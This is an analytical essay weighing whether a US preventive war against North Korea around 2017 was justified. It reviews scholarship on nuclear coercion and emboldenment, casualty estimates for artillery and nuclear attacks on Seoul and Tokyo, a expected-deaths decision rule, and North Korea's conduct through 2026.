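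The two camps distrust each other's data. On the blog The Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) objected that weak states seem to make more successful threats than strong ones in Sechser and Fuhrmann's results, which he took as proof of bad coding. A reader suggested that weak states only make threats when the odds favor them. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that the crises in Kroenig's data often contain no threat at all. In 1964, for example, the Soviet Union denounced an operation in which American planes flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages. The data set codes this as an American victory over the Soviets, though nobody had demanded anything of them. The dispute continued in 2026, when the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* called the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent and the history its supporters cite selective.

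Scholars disagree about when nuclear blackmail works, but Kim should usually lose on either of two leading accounts. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that it rarely works for anyone. Kroenig argues that it favors the side with more weapons, and in 2017 the American stockpile of nearly 4,000 warheads was more than sixty times the highest estimate of Kim's.

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin's research suggests his odds are somewhat better. Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) reports their finding that superiority is associated with victory only when the two arsenals are of similar size. When one side had at least 18 times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred it 82 percent of the time. A side with at least 50 times as many always failed, though there have been few such crises. Their article, *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, explains that a very weak state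 gives in before a crisis starts unless giving in would also threaten its existence, so the weak states that do enter crises will run enormous risks. In the formula above, *V* for these states is survival.

This helps explain why the United States has found it so hard to coerce North Korea. It gives Kim less reason to expect success when he is the one coercing, because he can survive without breaking up the American alliance, as his family has since 1953. He would have as much at stake as the weak states in these crises only if he believed the alliance was about to destroy him.

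The main weakness of the statistics is that most of the cases involved no nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon if refused. They judged about 30 percent successful: the American threats against Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and one of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. The state making the threat had the larger arsenal each time. They also think nobody can predict the outcome from the balance of forces when the target saw the threat coming, because targets that expected to give way would already have done so.

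Ten cases cannot rule out McMaster's scenario. Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample stops five years before North Korea's first nuclear test, and none of their failed nuclear challengers was a small state threatening a superpower's city to break an alliance. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* also objected that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build the bomb. Their threats might fail for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Even so, the evidence suggests that a demand out of the blue would probably fail, although American intelligence agencies expected in 2023 that Kim would use his weapons for coercion.

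Kim would do better to use his missiles to limit a war already under way. Perkovich quotes the Yale scholar Paul Bracken, who imagined Washington pressing Seoul "not to take Pyongyang" during a conflict. Kim would then be threatening Los Angeles to save his regime, which is deterrence, and a US president would have much more reason to believe him.

### Aggression under nuclear protection

If Kim can count on that kind of restraint, he may be more willing to start a fight. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur expects nuclear weapons to make states more aggressive if they have weak conventional forces and want to change the status quo. North Korea fits that description. The leading example is Pakistan, which sent troops into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, and fought a short war there.

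Bell (2015), in *Beyond Emboldenment*, argued that "emboldenment", the term scholars usually use, covers several effects of nuclear weapons on a state's behavior that should be kept apart. Aggression means pursuing existing aims more belligerently, as Pakistan did in Kashmir. Expansion means taking on new aims, allies or enemies. Independence means acting against the wishes of an ally, as France did when it left NATO's command structure after getting the bomb. Nuclear weapons may also make a state stand firmer when challenged, support its own allies more strongly, or compromise more readily. Bell found that nuclear weapons made Britain firmer, more independent and more supportive of its junior allies, but no more aggressive or expansionist.

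In North Korea's case, more frequent shelling of South Korean islands would be aggression, sending weapons or soldiers to a war on another continent would be expansion, and ignoring China's wishes would be independence. Bell cites the Korea specialist Jonathan Pollack, who thought a key motive for the nuclear program was "the desire to be answerable to no external power." Such independence would not necessarily start a war, but it would weaken any plan that relies on China to persuade Kim to give up his arsenal.

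Bell's example of Soviet expansion may weaken Rice's use of the Soviet Union as a precedent for toleration. The Soviet Union did not seem to become more aggressive in Europe after its first nuclear test in 1949. But Stalin dropped his earlier opposition to Kim Il Sung's plan to attack South Korea, and supplied the North's army with substantial military equipment. He had other reasons too, including the communist victory in China. But if the bomb contributed to his change of mind, the Korean War is part of the Soviet precedent.

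*The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, a reply to Bell, objected that his categories are very hard to separate from aggression in practice, and that his own evidence shows Britain authorizing aggression with limited aims. Bell writes that his later book found that countries are not "generically 'emboldened'" but change their foreign policies according to their political priorities. This finding is not very reassuring about North Korea, which has wanted to rule the whole peninsula for most of its history.

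Sechser and Fuhrmann found little statistical evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive. Perkovich reports their finding that in 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, states with nuclear weapons won concessions 35 percent of the time and states without them 36 percent. In 23 military confrontations over territory after 1945, force brought no major gain 70 percent of the time. States also did not make noticeably more threats or escalate more often after acquiring nuclear weapons.

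But an attack that gains nothing still kills people. Pakistan won no territory from India, yet Perkovich accepts that Pakistan's arsenal deters India from major punitive operations in the Pakistani heartland. Even if a South Korean government was sure of keeping all its territory, it would worry about being attacked and similarly deterred from major retaliation. American nuclear superiority may not prevent such crises either. According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, having the larger arsenal does not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis.

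North Korea was violent long before it had nuclear weapons. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in Seoul in 1968, its agents bombed a visiting South Korean delegation in Rangoon in 1983, and two more agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987. Attacks since its first nuclear test are therefore evidence that the weapons emboldened it only if those attacks have been more frequent or more severe than earlier ones.

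McMaster worried about attacks too small to justify massive retaliation. He often recommended *The Unquiet Frontier*, in which Jakub Grygiel and Wess Mitchell argue that America's rivals prefer limited, ambiguous acts for this reason. They propose putting more American weapons and troops alongside exposed allies so that small attacks fail. Rice could have done this without changing her policy, and it does not require a preventive attack.

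### Transfer and loss of control

Even a rational Kim could sell nuclear weapons if he were short of money. He would weigh the price against what he would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Rice tried to make that loss as large as possible by treating a proven transfer of nuclear weapons like a nuclear attack.

A threat to destroy North Korea for selling nuclear technology is most believable if the sale is of a complete weapon, which Kim would also be reluctant to sell from such a small arsenal. The threat is much less believable for material or know-how. No president is likely to destroy a whole country, and risk an American city, because it sold parts for enriching uranium. When Israel bombed a reactor that North Koreans were building in Syria in 2007, the United States did not attack North Korea for its role in the project.

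Deterrence is least useful in a coup or a collapse, when Kim may no longer control the weapons. In a North Korean civil war, a general with two warheads might fire them, trade them for a way out of the country or keep them for his own protection, and Washington might not know who he was. In 2011 Bruce Bennett and Jennifer Lind estimated that stabilizing North Korea after a collapse would take 260,000 to 400,000 troops, even if the collapse was fairly peaceful. Part of their job would be to find the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

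The risk of collapse also accumulates over time. A hypothetical 1 percent chance each year would come to about 26 percent over thirty years, and Rice's policy had no end date. But a preventive war that brought down Kim would create the same chaos immediately, with American and South Korean troops in the middle of it. The danger of loose warheads therefore supports reducing their number and securing them better, but it is a rather poor reason for war.

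### Bolton and Graham

A case for attacking North Korea has to explain both why Kim is dangerous and why waiting would be worse than attacking. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, tried to do this in a February 2018 Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Gatestone Institute. He replaced McMaster as national security adviser shortly afterward.

Bolton rejected the objection that North Korea posed no imminent threat, arguing that opponents of a strike relied on an idea of imminence from the age of steam. In 1837 British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that Canadian rebels had used to carry weapons. The American statesman Daniel Webster protested that self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation." Bolton argued that necessity means something different when a missile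 can arrive in minutes. He drew a comparison with territorial waters, which once extended three miles because a cannonball could fly no farther, and which American presidents expanded as technology changed. He also argued that because American intelligence on North Korea had gaps, waiting until the last minute risked striking after Kim already had a working missile.

The American Conservative objected that North Korea was not preparing an attack, so Bolton was defending a preventive war and calling it pre-emption. That seems right. Fast missiles leave less time to decide once the enemy starts preparing a launch, but having them does not show that the enemy intends to launch. By Bolton's standard, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have been justified in attacking the other on any day after the other had intercontinental missiles.

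Bolton was more persuasive about the harm of inaction. Carnegie Endowment (2018) quotes him warning of nuclear blackmail and of weapons that could disable the American electrical grid with an electromagnetic pulse. If America failed to act, he said, every would-be nuclear state would learn that it could wear the United States down by waiting. That harm does not depend on what Kim does with his weapons. Bolton also borrowed Franklin Roosevelt's line about crushing a rattlesnake poised to strike, which again assumes that an attack is imminent.

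Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, told NBC on August 1, 2017, that Trump would fight rather than let North Korea have a missile that could hit America, and that if thousands died, they would die over there and not here. Early in 2018 he told CNN that the damage from a war would be worth it for long-term stability and national security.

Graham at least made the comparison that a preventive attack requires, between a large loss now and a possibly larger one later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a war would kill 300,000 people and reliably prevent a nuclear strike that would kill 3 million. If every life counts equally, the war saves lives on average only when the chance of the strike is above 10 percent. If only American lives count and the fighting stays in Korea, a far smaller chance is enough, but the American lives saved on average must still outnumber the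 American troops and civilians killed in South Korea.

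## What would a preventive war have cost?

Bolton and Graham both wanted to fight before North Korea finished its missiles. The bargaining theory that Idomoto and Kang applied to Korea explains when that makes sense. War destroys things both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon argued that one reason governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise restraint. It may sincerely offer good terms today, but once it is stronger it can demand better ones, and no court can enforce the old bargain. A rival that expects this may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this "commitment problem" leads to war when power shifts far enough and fast enough.

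Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington and Pyongyang are arguing over something worth 100 points this year and another 100 next year. If the United States fights now, it has a 90 percent chance of winning both and loses 30 points in the war, so it expects 150. If it waits, Kim can give up at most 100 this year. By next year his missiles will have cut the American chance of victory to 50 percent. A war would then be worth only 20 points to Washington, so Kim has no reason to concede more than 20. Waiting therefore brings at most 120, and the United States attacks even if Kim offers all 100 this year. But if it would lose 90 points in the war, fighting now brings only 90, and Washington would rather take the 100 Kim can offer this year.

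The theory therefore explains McMaster's hurry without showing that he was right, because the answer depends on the price of the war.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that the weaker state chooses whether to arm at all. If its enemy were certain to detect a weapons program and attack, the state would not start one, because it would gain nothing and be attacked. They therefore expected preventive wars mainly when a program is partly hidden. The weaker state gambles that it won't be caught, and the stronger one sometimes attacks to stop a program that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

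By 2017 North Korea had been announcing nuclear tests for eleven years. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a state that arms this openly probably thinks its enemy will decide an attack is not worth the losses. The uncertainty was about how many weapons Kim had and where he kept them.

### What a war without nuclear weapons might have cost

The United States came close to bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, military leaders told Bill Clinton that May that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. General Gary Luck, who commanded the American forces in Korea, thought as many as a million people might die. Both estimates were for a full-scale war on the peninsula, not a brief exchange of fire.

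The best-known estimate from 2017, in the Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge*, was that 30,000 to 300,000 people would die in the first days of fighting, even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. The range came from a review of published estimates. Lawrence (2017), in *The CRS Casualty Estimates*, complained that the service seemed to have done no analysis of its own and had relied largely on news articles. According to a footnote in the service's report, some of the estimates it reviewed included chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the top of the "conventional" range may include deaths from those weapons.

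The range also relied on a claim that North Korea could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. That looks impossible on the figures in *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025). North Korea has thousands of guns, but most cannot reach Seoul. After allowing for weapons that are broken or deployed elsewhere, *Lost Seoul?* counts 162 long-range guns and 162 rocket launchers available for an attack on the city. Each launcher holds at most 22 rockets, so together the launchers could fire fewer than 3,600 before reloading. Each gun can fire about two shells every five minutes.

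Casualty figures include the wounded, though many people read them as death tolls. *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett, 2020), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that five hypothetical artillery attacks would cause from about 4,500 to more than 200,000 casualties. In the worst case, International Business Times reported, North Korea would fire 385,000 rounds in an hour. For an hour's barrage on Seoul, RAND expected between 87,600 and 130,000 casualties, of whom 6,620 to 10,680, or about 8 percent, would die. Deaths would keep rising if the shelling went on.

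Anderson and Press expect fewer deaths still. They modeled, minute by minute, how North Korea would fire, how allied fire would destroy its guns, and how Seoul's residents would move into shelters. They assume that a shell kills a tenth of the people within 10 meters of it. At the density they use, that circle holds about ten people, so each shell that explodes while people are still exposed kills about one. Roger Cavazos, whose 2012 study for the Nautilus Institute was among the Congressional Research Service's sources, assumed that a shell kills everyone within 12 meters, which would be about fourteen people at the same density. He also assumed that the allies would destroy only 1 percent of North Korea's artillery an hour, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, and he estimated around 30,000 deaths.

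Anderson and Press estimate that about 2,600 civilians would die in Seoul if North Korea opened fire during a crisis, more than 2,000 of them almost immediately. The launchers would take about 35 minutes to reload, and by then most people would be under cover and allied rockets would have hit many of the guns. Anderson and Press estimate 700 to 1,100 deaths if the allies attacked the artillery first. They ran the crisis case 10,000 times with different inputs, and nine-tenths of the runs produced between 470 and 3,887 deaths. They assume more deaths per shell than the record of past attacks on cities suggests, including the Blitz and the siege of Sarajevo.

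Their estimate is the best documented of these, but it counts only civilians killed in Seoul by high explosive. It leaves out soldiers, North Koreans, the towns nearer the border, the wounded and any use of chemical weapons. It also assumes the South Korean arsenal of about 2024, which was better at destroying artillery than the one McMaster could have counted on. The difference probably matters less than it sounds, because most of the deaths in the estimate occur before the allies fire back.

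If Anderson and Press are roughly right, Americans in 2017 were deterred partly by a threat they had exaggerated. That August, Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, said, "There's no military solution here, they got us." His reason was that nobody had shown him how to keep 10 million people in Seoul from dying in the first half hour of a war.

### What nuclear retaliation might have cost

The artillery figures assume that Kim would not use his nuclear weapons while the United States tried to destroy them. Michael Zagurek's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (38 North, 2017) estimated what would happen if Kim did use them. Zagurek supposed that North Korea had 25 working warheads and, when attacked, fired all of them at the two cities. He calculated the results for seven explosive yields, and for a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance that each warhead would detonate over its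 target.

Zagurek estimated between about 400,000 and 2 million deaths if North Korea's warheads had yields of 15 to 25 kilotons, as analysts then believed. The highest case at those yields was 2.1 million dead and 7.7 million injured. If North Korea had fitted the same number of missiles with thermonuclear warheads, the range would have been 1.3 to 3.8 million deaths. A single 250-kiloton warhead over Seoul would have killed about 783,000 people, according to Fox News. These estimates are rough because Zagurek worked from blast pressure and average population density, and left out variables such as radioactive fallout, shelter and the time of day. A later, separate simulation by Nagasaki University and the Nautilus Institute, with its own scenarios, also reached a maximum of 2.1 million deaths in a nuclear war between the United States and North Korea, The Asia Business Daily reported.

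Zagurek estimated how many people could die if the United States attacked North Korea. In his scenario, the United States uses force in response to another missile or nuclear test, and Kim takes this as an attempt to remove him and fires everything he has. Supporters of a preventive attack cited death tolls of this size to show what might happen if America waited. The attack itself could cause the same deaths, so a fair comparison has to count them on both sides.

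Anderson and Press think the weakness of North Korea's army makes nuclear use more likely. If allied rockets destroyed its artillery within an hour or two, its front-line troops might run, and Kim would have little except nuclear weapons left to stop the war. So their low estimate for Seoul is no reason to think a war would have done little harm overall.

### Why an attack would probably have missed some weapons

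It would have been very hard to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying every weapon before Kim could use it. The Congressional Research Service found little public information about how many warheads North Korea had or where it kept them, and thought many of the sites were underground and reinforced. North Korea was also developing solid-fuel missiles on mobile launchers, which crews can move and fire faster than older liquid-fuel ones. Many of its missile factories were in the mountains near the Chinese border, and it had a submarine that might have been able to launch a missile.

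If American forces had a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 25 warheads, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, their chance of destroying all 25 would be 0.9 to the 25th power, or about 7 percent. For even odds of destroying them all, they would need better than a 97 percent chance against each one. In practice the failures would probably cluster, because a cave unknown to American intelligence might hold several warheads.

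American and South Korean forces could have searched for the weapons on the ground, but they would have lost the element of surprise. South Korean official sources put possible American reinforcements in a war at up to 690,000 troops, 160 ships and 2,000 aircraft. Kim would have noticed even a much smaller buildup, and could have scattered his missiles or fired them. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought air strikes would set the program back several years at best. Others proposed a limited "bloody nose" strike, the kind Posen and Cha criticized, which would have hit a launch pad or a few facilities and left most of the arsenal in place.

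### When would a war have saved lives?

These estimates allow a fuller version of Graham's comparison between deaths now and deaths later. On average, a preventive war saves lives only if

*s* × *p* × *H* > *W*

where *p* is the chance that North Korea would someday use its nuclear weapons if the United States tolerated them, and *H* is the number of people who would die if it did. An attack removes only part of that risk, because some weapons may survive and North Korea may rebuild, so *s* is the share it removes. *W* is the number of deaths to expect in the preventive war itself.

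As an illustration, let *H* be 2.1 million deaths, from the top of Zagurek's range for the yields of the time. Suppose also that an attack would remove 70 percent of the risk and that the war would kill 100,000 people, which is well inside the Congressional Research Service's range. If Kim was otherwise certain to use his weapons, the war would prevent an expected 0.7 × 2.1 million = 1.47 million deaths, and proportionately fewer if he only might have used them. The war would therefore prevent as many deaths as it caused if the chance of eventual nuclear use was 100,000 / 1.47 million, or about 7 percent. On this count alone, anyone who put the chance higher than that should have favored war.

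But that calculation assumes the war stays conventional. If there is a 25 percent chance that it ends in the same nuclear attack on Seoul and Tokyo, the expected deaths rise by a quarter of 2.1 million, to 625,000, and *p* would then have to exceed about 43 percent. If North Korea kept its weapons for thirty years, the first threshold would mean a risk of about 0.24 percent a year, and the second a little under 2 percent.

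The table shows how the threshold changes with the other estimates, keeping *s* at 0.7 and *H* at 2.1 million:

| Deaths if the war stays conventional | Chance that the war goes nuclear | Expected deaths in the war | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 7% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 530,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 625,000 | 43% |
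| 300,000 | 25% | 825,000 | 56% |

The long argument over artillery deaths matters a great deal if the war is certain to stay conventional, but much less if it could go nuclear. Even if the conventional death toll were in the thousands, a war with a one-in-four chance of going nuclear would be justified only if the chance of eventual nuclear use without it were at least 36 percent.

Advocates of war could answer that North Korea's arsenal was going to grow, so *H* would be far larger than 2.1 million by the time Kim used it. This is a good argument for acting early if the larger *H* applies only to later years. With *H* at 3.8 million in the future and 2.1 million in a war now, the second-to-last threshold falls from 43 to about 23 percent. But if North Korea could also have used thermonuclear warheads in the earlier war, *H* is 3.8 million in both cases and the threshold falls only to about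 39 percent. When *H* is the same in both cases, the threshold can't fall below the chance that the war goes nuclear divided by *s*, which is about 36 percent here, and no value of *H* can justify a war that is more likely to cause a nuclear attack than to prevent one.

Nobody had a good way to estimate *p* in 2017. Someone impressed by the Soviet and Chinese precedents might have said 2 percent, while someone who thought Kim might be irrational could have said 50. McMaster never gave a number, but to justify a war likely to kill hundreds of thousands of people, he needed to think that nuclear use was fairly likely, not just that deterrence *might* fail.

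The rule leaves out several things that favor prevention, including the dangers of nuclear transfer and blackmail and Bolton's worry about the lesson other would-be nuclear states would draw. A conventional war could also break out even if the arsenal were tolerated. A successful war might have freed the 80,000 to 120,000 people in North Korea's prison camps, if they survived it.

It also leaves out costs that count against a war. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2010 RAND estimate that even a conventional war could cost South Korea 60 to 70 percent of a year's national income. China might have intervened. In August 2017 the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper group, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea attacked American soil first, but should stop the United States and South Korea from overthrowing Kim. In the Korean War, China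 lost more than 400,000 troops, and about 374,000 South Korean civilians died.

The deaths in a preventive war are immediate and irreversible, whereas tolerating the arsenal leaves time to negotiate it down or for the regime to change. A government that tolerates the arsenal can also lower *p* by making its threats and assurances clearer, as Sagan wanted. Preventive war should therefore be compared with the best version of toleration, not with doing nothing.

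Finally, the rule counts every life equally, which Graham did not. Most of the dead would have been Koreans and possibly Japanese, killed to reduce a danger that Americans had only recently begun to share. South Koreans had lived within range of the North's weapons for decades and most opposed an attack, but an American president could have started the war without their consent.

### Would Americans have supported an attack?

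Sagan later worked with Alida Haworth and Benjamin Valentino to study how Americans weighed these lives. Their 2019 paper, *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, reported a survey experiment, in which researchers give different people different versions of a story and compare their answers. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,000 Americans, who read that North Korea had tested a long-range missile and that their government was considering how to respond. Some versions described a conventional attack and others a nuclear one.

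Most Americans surveyed did not want an attack, but about a third did, according to Hot Air's *One-third of Americans would support a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea* (2019). (The headline should say "preventive," not "preemptive.") For many of these supporters, it made no significant difference whether the attack was conventional or a nuclear strike expected to kill a million North Korean civilians.

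They seem to have left enemy civilians out of *W* in the decision rule. A survey is a poor guide to how people would behave in a real crisis, when they would hear from generals, allies and opponents of the war, and might fear for themselves. Still, the result weakens the assumption that public horror at the death toll would have stopped a president who wanted to attack. It also weakens the view that American threats in 2017 were obviously a bluff, so Kim had some reason to believe them.

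### The risk of war by accident

Kim's belief raised the risk of the unwanted war that Sagan feared. On September 23, 2017, American bombers flew off North Korea's east coast, farther north of the Demilitarized Zone than any American fighter or bomber had gone that century. Two days later North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said that Trump had declared war and that his country had the right to shoot down American bombers even outside its airspace. If a North Korean crew had tried to shoot one down, Trump would have had to decide within hours whether to retaliate and what to strike.

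An evacuation of Americans from South Korea may have been the most dangerous signal that Trump considered sending. At least 100,000 American citizens lived there, and evacuating them before a war would have saved many lives, but Kim would also expect to see an evacuation just before an attack. Bob Woodward's *Fear* (2018) recounts that in early December 2017 the White House received a warning that a senior North Korean official, Ri Su Yong, had told intermediaries that the North would take an evacuation as a sign of imminent attack. Trump nevertheless proposed that winter to announce on Twitter that he was pulling the families of American troops out of South Korea. Pentagon officials were alarmed, and he did not post it. The fake evacuation messages of September had already shown how easily such an order could reach people's phones.

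On January 13, 2018, people in Hawaii received an emergency phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. A state employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistakenly reported a North Korean launch and corrected itself within minutes. Neither mistake came from the military's own warning systems, and there is no evidence that either brought American forces close to firing. They were dangerous mainly because a North Korean attack had become believable enough for people to act on the alert. A similar mistake in Pyongyang would have been worse, because Kim had fewer satellites and radars to check it with and more reason to fear losing his weapons if he waited.

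The allies also had a reason to hurry, because in Anderson and Press's model, attacking North Korea's artillery first during a crisis prevents most of the deaths in Seoul. A South Korean president who thought war was coming anyway might have been tempted to attack. But attacking first would have ended any chance of avoiding war. Chinese leaders might also have mistaken bombers and cruise missiles approaching from the sea for an attack on China, and warning them in advance would have risked a leak to North Korea.

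Threatening a preventive attack put lives at risk even if nobody meant to carry it out. If the threats and counterthreats of those months created a 2 percent chance of the war in the example above, with its 625,000 expected deaths, that risk amounted to 12,500 expected deaths. The threats alone would not have destroyed any missiles, so they could have been worth the risk only if they made Kim give something up or persuaded China to press him harder.

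## Has North Korea been deterred since 2017?

Neither the United States nor North Korea carried out its threats of 2017. The United States did not attack, and by late November 2026 Kim had not used a nuclear weapon on anyone, although he had tested missiles that could reach all of the United States. Rice's main prediction has therefore held for nine years. McMaster's fear of blackmail and the prediction that nuclear weapons would embolden Kim to attack the South need to be tested separately.

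### Attacks that killed people in South Korea

North Korea does so many hostile things that whether it has been deterred depends on which of them one counts. A strict rule is to count an attack only if North Korean forces or agents deliberately killed somebody in South Korea or its waters, and North Korea either admitted it or was blamed by an official investigation. This leaves out missile tests, border crossings and attacks that only wounded people.

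Two attacks since the first nuclear test clearly qualify, both in 2010. On March 26 an explosion broke the South Korean corvette Cheonan in half and killed 46 sailors. A South Korean-led group with members from five other countries blamed a North Korean torpedo, according to prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (2014), who examined both attacks. North Korea denied responsibility. On November 23 North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and admitted doing so. The UN Command in Korea counted 170 rounds, 90 of which fell in the sea. Stars and Stripes reported that the shelling killed four people and that the South fired 80 shells in reply.

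| Period | Length | Lethal attacks | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Il, after the first nuclear test (October 2006 to December 2011) | 5 years | 2 | 50 |
| Kim Jong Un, before the first ICBM (December 2011 to July 2017) | 5½ years | 0 | 0 |
| Kim Jong Un, after the first ICBM (July 2017 to November 2026) | 9½ years | 0 clear cases, 1 uncertain | 0 or 1 |

In the autumn of 2026 a South Korean sergeant died at the border with external wounds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *South Korean sergeant killed on North Korean border*. Landmines had already wounded three South Korean soldiers south of the dividing line on September 21. It is uncertain whether North Koreans killed the sergeant, and his death belongs in the count only if they did.

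The rule also leaves out two South Koreans whom North Korean soldiers shot dead on the North's side of the border, a tourist in 2008 and a fisheries official in 2020. Counting them would add one death before the ICBM and one after, which would not change the comparison much.

By this count, North Korea has not become more violent since it gained the ability to hit America. It has been less deadly than it was in 2010, and far less deadly than in the 1980s, when it carried out the Rangoon and airliner bombings.

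But there have been too few attacks to show that anything has improved. North Korea carried out two in the eleven years before the first ICBM, or one every five or six years. If attacks had continued at random at that rate, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing none in the next nine and a half years. The calm also began too early for the ICBM to explain it. Mizokami noted in The National Interest that North Korea's artillery had been "generally quiet" since Kim Jong Un took power in 2011.

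### Missile tests, drones and the border

Kim has been much more active in ways that kill nobody. Hess (2018), in *Why Does North Korea Engage in Provocations?*, counted 88 provocations between January 2012 and November 2016, about 18 a year. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, lists more than 460 since 1958. Its entries from the end of April 2025 to early July 2026 include 29 tests or firings of missiles, rockets, artillery and engines, two border crossings, and the unveiling of a nuclear-powered submarine. That comes to about 27 a year, though the two lists may define provocations differently.

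Some of these tests were also threats. In May 2025 North Korea fired short-range missiles to simulate nuclear attacks on American and South Korean forces. On June 25, 2026, the anniversary of the start of the Korean War, Kim watched a test of a missile that can carry a tactical nuclear warhead. State media claimed it could do "fatal damage" to South Korean airfields, ports and power facilities. South Korea gave no public sign that it had detected the launch, which CSIS Beyond Parallel called unprecedented.

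North Korea tested ICBMs, its longest-range missiles, in 2017 and not again until 2022, according to Nikitin and Gettinger's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons And Missile Programs*. An American official told Congress that it conducted more than a dozen ICBM flight tests between 2022 and 2024. In 2026 it was still testing shorter-range ballistic missiles in most months.

North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 3, 2017. In 2018 it announced that it had achieved its goals and would stop testing, and it blew up the entrances to two test tunnels. In 2022 it began restoring tunnels at the site. American intelligence agencies warned that March that both ICBM and nuclear tests might resume that year, according to Joselgina's *US Intelligence Agencies*. Only the ICBM tests did. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought North Korea could carry out a seventh nuclear test whenever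 it chose.

Drones have brought the two Koreas closer to a clash. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed into the South, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang and made threats, but did not attack. South Korean prosecutors later charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering such flights to provoke the North.

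On land, North Korean soldiers crossed the Military Demarcation Line, the actual border inside the Demilitarized Zone, 17 times in 2025. In August 2026 several more crossed, probably on patrol, and went back when South Korean troops fired warning shots, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea fired warning shots after North Korean soldiers crossed demarcation line* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026) links many of the earlier crossings to work on border fortifications, which North Korea stepped up after declaring in late 2023 that the two Koreas were "two states hostile to each other." On October 19, 2025, about 20 soldiers crossed, apparently while clearing land or laying mines. Mines would obstruct a North Korean invasion, so laying them suggests that the North was not planning one.

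These crossings could still lead to a war that nobody wants, which was Sagan's main fear. A warning shot might hit someone, and the soldiers on the other side might shoot back.

### What American intelligence expected

The fullest official forecast of Kim's behavior is the National Intelligence Council's *North Korea* (2023), a National Intelligence Estimate. These estimates are the most authoritative written judgments of the American intelligence agencies. The council finished this one in January 2023, and the government declassified its main judgments that June. It considered three ways in which Kim might use a growing nuclear arsenal up to 2030:

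- In the coercive scenario, he makes threats and perhaps uses limited force to win political objectives, while trying to avoid retaliation that could bring down his regime. He counts on his nuclear weapons to deter a strong response.
- In the offensive scenario, he uses force, possibly including nuclear weapons, to dominate the peninsula.
- In the defensive scenario, he keeps the weapons only as a deterrent and gives up coercion.

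The council judged coercion by far the most likely strategy, the offensive strategy "much less likely," and the defensive one "very unlikely." It also judged that Kim was unlikely to use nuclear weapons unless he believed both that his regime was in peril and that he could not achieve his goals with conventional or chemical weapons.

That last judgment supports Rice, as does the low likelihood of an offensive strategy. But McMaster could point out that the agencies expected Kim to use his nuclear weapons for more than defense. They thought the weapons might embolden him to take greater conventional risks, possibly including lethal attacks, because he trusted them to limit the American and South Korean response.

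The estimate gives much less support to the case for preventive war. An American attack on North Korea's weapons would probably convince Kim that his regime was in peril, and the agencies thought he might use the weapons if he believed that.

So far Kim has done roughly what the council expected. It noted that he had relied "largely on non-lethal coercive measures," and there has been no clear lethal attack on the South since. His coercion has gained him little. The U.S.-South Korean alliance survives, and the South still refuses to recognize the North as a nuclear state. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, said Kim wanted "at least tacit recognition as a nuclear weapons power," according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korean leader has 'no intention' of negotiating away nuclear weapons* (2025). He may be getting closer to that recognition. In August 2026 Trump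 said that North Korea had 57 "very powerful" nuclear weapons and that he would meet Kim later in the year.

Markus Garlauskas, the national intelligence officer for North Korea from 2014 to 2020, found some important omissions in the published judgments. In an article for the Atlantic Council, he warned that Kim might be much more likely to attack during a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. South Korea might also decide to build its own bomb. Kim would then have a reason to strike before the bomb was ready, similar to McMaster's reasoning about North Korea.

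Garlauskas still called preventive war against the North "reckless." He wanted the allies to pay more attention to small, gradual acts of coercion, and to prepare for a nuclear war even though they did not expect one.

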